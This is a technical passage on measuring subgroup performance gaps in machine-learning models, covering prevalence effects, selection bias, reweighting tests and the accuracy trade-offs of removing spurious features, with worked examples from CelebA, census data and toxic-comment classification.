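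The same effect complicates *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, a 2026 study that searched for subgroups in which a model was unusually bad at detecting an enlarged heart. Across the subgroups the study found, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.98, and the share of patients with the condition from 0.08 to 0.61. The study treats sensitivity as independent of how common the condition is, but the simulation shows that this doesn't hold for a model that recognises the subgroup.

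The area under the ROC curve is a better guide here because it measures how well the model ranks patients within a subgroup. It is 0.92 for both subgroups in the simulation. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 in the clinical study, which is harder to explain by prevalence alone.

### Selection bias

If the test data aren't representative, every score computed from them can be wrong about the target population. Pfohl and colleagues simulate a dataset that includes 80% of the people without a condition. It includes 50% of the people with the condition in one subgroup and 25% in the other. Selection changes the odds of the condition among people with the same measurements:

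$$\text{odds in the data} = \text{odds in the population} \times \frac{P(\text{selected} \mid Y=1, a)}{P(\text{selected} \mid Y=0, a)}$$

The last factor is 0.625 for the first subgroup and 0.3125 for the second. Suppose a model that estimates risk perfectly for the people in the dataset gives one person from each subgroup a 38% risk. In the full population, people like the first have a 50% risk and people like the second 67%.

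A common check for this kind of unfairness is a conditional independence test, which checks whether the subgroup still helps predict the label once the model's score is known. Here the model would pass, because in the selected data a score of 38% means the same risk in both subgroups. Detecting the problem would require knowing how people entered the dataset.

If selection depends only on the subgroup or the model's inputs, the best model's risk estimates remain correct in the full population, though its average scores may change. If selection depends only on the label, the estimates are wrong, but a given score still corresponds to the same risk in every subgroup. If it depends on the label together with the subgroup or the inputs, the same score may correspond to different risks in different subgroups. Pfohl and colleagues simulated three of these cases, and the results matched the theory.

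Selection can also continue after a model goes into use. For example, a lender learns whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether rejected ones would have. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that training a decision rule to reduce the disparity measured among accepted people can produce a rule that masks the true disparity. Predicting the missing outcomes may help, but prediction errors also distort the estimate of fairness.

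### What weighting can repair

A developer who knows how the test data differ from the target population can sometimes correct the scores by reweighting. In the constructed example, suppose someone had recorded which of B's cases were hard and knew that 80% of cases in the population are easy. Giving each easy case a weight of 4 and each hard case a weight of 1/4 would then raise the estimate from 60% to the correct 90%. Reweighting works only if every kind of case in the population also appears in the test set and the labels are right.

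Pfohl and colleagues use weights to test whether a recorded variable $V$ explains a gap. For subgroup $a$, they compute

$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[m \mid A = a] - \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = P(A = a \mid V_i)$$

where $m_i$ is the model's score on person $i$, such as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a mistake. The weights make the whole population resemble the subgroup in $V$. If $T_a$ is close to zero, the subgroup's score is what one would expect from its values of $V$.

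The right choice of $V$, the variable to weight by, depends on the causal structure. If the subgroups differ only in how common each input is, weighting by the inputs removes the gap between them. If they differ only in how common the label is, weighting by the label removes it, provided that the model doesn't use the subgroup. In other cases, neither weighting is enough in general. Simulations with 50,000 training and 20,000 test examples for each structure generally agreed with these predictions.

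They also tried the method on census survey data from California, with subgroups defined by race and ethnicity. When the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, differences in the inputs explained much of the gap, and giving the model a person's subgroup helped only a little. When the task was to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance, the inputs generally didn't explain the gaps, and including the subgroup improved predictions for nearly every subgroup. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these data, so the results offer clues about it but don't test the method.

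A very poor model can have a $T_a$ of zero if it ignores the subgroup and the inputs explain the gap, so the test can't separate unavoidable errors from errors that more training data would fix. The test also requires a record of each person's subgroup, which is often missing.

With such a record, retraining experiments can narrow down the causes further. Schrouff and colleagues did this for blond-hair classification in CelebA. Training on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still far below the average of 83.9%. Pretraining the network raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% but didn't clearly reduce the difference in error rates between men and women, so poor features probably weren't the main problem. When they penalised the model for using gender, worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%. They took this as a sign of another correlated factor, though they found no strong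 candidate among the recorded attributes.

### Is balanced data the right ideal?

The ideal reference distribution makes every combination of label and spurious feature equally common. This is sensible for blond hair and gender if the aim is to recognise hair colour in anyone. For Alzheimer's disease and age, however, half of all young adults in this distribution would have the disease, and a model trained on it would greatly overestimate their risk. Jones and colleagues therefore propose a different reference, the data that would exist with only the harmful links removed. People who disagree about which links are harmful will then also disagree about whether a model has failed.

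If the deployment data have the same distribution as the training data, hiding the subgroup can't improve the best possible predictions. Jones and Glocker prove that, in this case, removing subgroup information that standard training would use also removes information about the label. This may explain why earlier comparisons on such data found no consistent benefit from methods that hide the subgroup. Those methods can help when the link between subgroup and label is absent in deployment, but a test set with the same link as the training data wouldn't show this benefit.

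Balancing can also create new correlations. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are independent, and each is present in half of the examples. The label is positive with probability 0.2 if neither is present, 0.4 with only the spurious one, 0.6 with only the core one, and 0.8 with both. Reweighting the data so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label makes the core feature present in 54% of the examples without the spurious feature and 46% of those with it. Forcing a model to discard everything correlated with the spurious feature would then remove some information about the core feature.

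Schrouff and colleagues saw this problem when predicting whether readers would find a product review helpful. In this task the text affects the label, whereas in a photograph the kind of object affects the image. Penalizing the model for using an artificial spurious feature worked better on the original data than on balanced data.

### When removing a spurious feature hurts

A feature that adds no information about the label can still improve accuracy. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows how this happens when a model has more parameters than training examples. Many parameter settings then fit the data perfectly, and training tends to find the one with the smallest weights.

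In their example, there are three core features and the true label is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$. The spurious feature is $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, so it contains nothing that the core features don't. The only training example has $z = (1, 0, 0)$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the smallest weights that fit are $(2, 0, 0)$. With $s$, the model can put a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, which gives a smaller sum of squares (2 instead of 4). Substituting the definition of $s$ gives the two models' predictions:

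$$\hat y_{\text{without } s} = 2z_1, \qquad \hat y_{\text{with } s} = 2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$$

The model with $s$ has the right weight on $z_2$, even though $z_2$ did not vary in its training data. Its weight on $z_3$ is off by 4, while the weight in the model without $s$ is off by 2. Removing $s$ therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in $z_2$ and helps one whose members differ mainly in $z_3$.

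Khani and Liang also prove that removing the spurious feature can raise or lower the error even if the feature and the label are independent in both training and test data. Which happens depends on how the core features are distributed.

They tested this on CelebA with 1,000 labelled photographs. The task was to tell whether a person is wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was earrings.

| Group | Share of data | With earrings feature | Without it |
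|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Removing the feature lowers average performance by one point but raises the worst group's by 26, so the choice depends on whether one cares more about the total number of mistakes or about the worst group. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) supports reporting worst-group performance alongside the average because it describes the group most likely to be harmed by an error. Sagawa and colleagues offer a more practical reason: the future mix of groups may be unknown. Putting the worst group first is convincing for lipstick, because nobody thinks earrings should count as lasting evidence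 of it, but it would be much less convincing for age and Alzheimer's disease.

Part of the trade-off comes from having little labelled data. In an artificial task with pairs of digits, the difference between the two models shrank as Khani and Liang added training examples. On CelebA, they used the model with the earrings feature to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without the feature on those labels. Average accuracy recovered to 83.2%, while accuracy on people with only earrings stayed at 58.7%.

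Khani and Liang's experiment on toxic comments is harder to judge. When they removed identity words, the largest accuracy gap between toxic comments mentioning different identities narrowed from 70.1 to 28.4 points. But among comments containing the word "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments and rose by 19 on harmless ones. They point out that some comments are toxic only because of the identity they mention, so removing the word removes real evidence. They also found biased labels, such as a comment marked toxic for saying that a user is gay. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have been agreement with wrong labels, and people would have to relabel the comments to measure how much.
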